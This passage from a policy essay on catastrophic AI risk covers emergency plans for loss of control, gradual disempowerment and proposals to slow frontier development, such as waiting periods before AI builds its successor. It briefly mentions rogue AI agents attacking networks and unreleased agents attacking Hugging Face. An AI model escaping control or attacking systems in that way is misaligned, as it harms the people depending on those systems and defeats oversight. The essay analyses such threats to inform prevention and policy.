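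Even a clear warning might not lead to action. Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. According to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, the United States has no federal plan for an AI system that crosses a dangerous threshold, although some states require companies to report incidents. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 at least lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

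Governments can practise their response before they have settled these questions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises could show which officials have the authority to disconnect a network, and whether they would use that authority when the evidence is uncertain.

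### Slow loss of influence

People could also lose control without any attack or escape. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, institutions could gradually stop responding to what people want, even if every AI does what its owner asks.

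Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, since governments that need little tax from their citizens often pay less attention to them. Norway is an exception, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. This suggests that countries should strengthen people's political rights, and perhaps their share of AI profits, before relying heavily on AI.

Gruetzemacher calls this process "slow capture" and classes it as an accident, which would make circuit-breakers the appropriate response. But they seem a poor fit, because slow capture has no single moment that would trigger them, and switching off AI becomes more harmful as people forget how to work without it. Losing AI for a month would be a serious disruption if it did 5 per cent of a country's work, but many people might die if it did 60 per cent, including most of the work of growing and delivering food.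 The loss of control would then be irrecoverable in practice, even though people could still switch the AI off.

Planners could define the hazard event as the point at which a country can no longer run its essential services without AI. Prevention would then mean keeping fallbacks like the one Ukraine's power companies used in 2015. If dependence on AI grows slowly, people have years to notice and change course, which is a reason for optimism. But each step towards dependence may save money, and a company or country that refuses to take it may lose out to competitors.

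### Proposals to slow down

Amodei proposes "pacing the frontier". Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Slowing down is prevention because it delays more dangerous systems, but it also supports resilience by giving society more time to build defences.

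Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying the dangers on the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. As in the dam example, waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, that learning may be limited, because a much stronger system may fail in ways that researchers cannot discover by studying today's models.

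In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The most specific measure addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, by requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on new frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

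A fixed wait has little effect when people do most of the work and a large effect when AI does:

| Time to build the next model | Generations per year without a wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 3.7 |

The wait would therefore serve its purpose of limiting a runaway process. But if each generation were a large improvement, nearly four generations a year could still be dangerously fast. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI makes a similar objection in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Two researchers at the AI Futures Project add that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so official approval could give false reassurance. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and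 a pause in advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei says companies can build AI safely but does not explain why he believes it. Mowshowitz also says the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised. Others distrust the motives behind the plan. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam fears that established companies would write rules to suit themselves and that the regulator would become a single point of failure.

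Some strategists would rather prepare without slowing down. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid strategic disasters and keep its options open whatever the pace of AI. Such preparations need no agreement with competitors, but faster AI progress leaves less time to finish them. Elon Musk has suggested that companies could withhold new abilities from the public while research continues, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse, but it wouldn't prevent incidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents that had not yet been released.

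The hardest problem is competition between countries. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks a slowdown of one or two years would greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Such a slowdown could therefore use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. To guard against this, he supports safeguards like those in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, including limits on the sale of advanced chips to China.

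Those limits might make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Both governments could still agree on narrower measures, such as a waiting period before AI builds its successor, if each could check that the other was complying. Such measures would reduce a danger that could destroy both countries, without requiring either to give up its place in the AI race.
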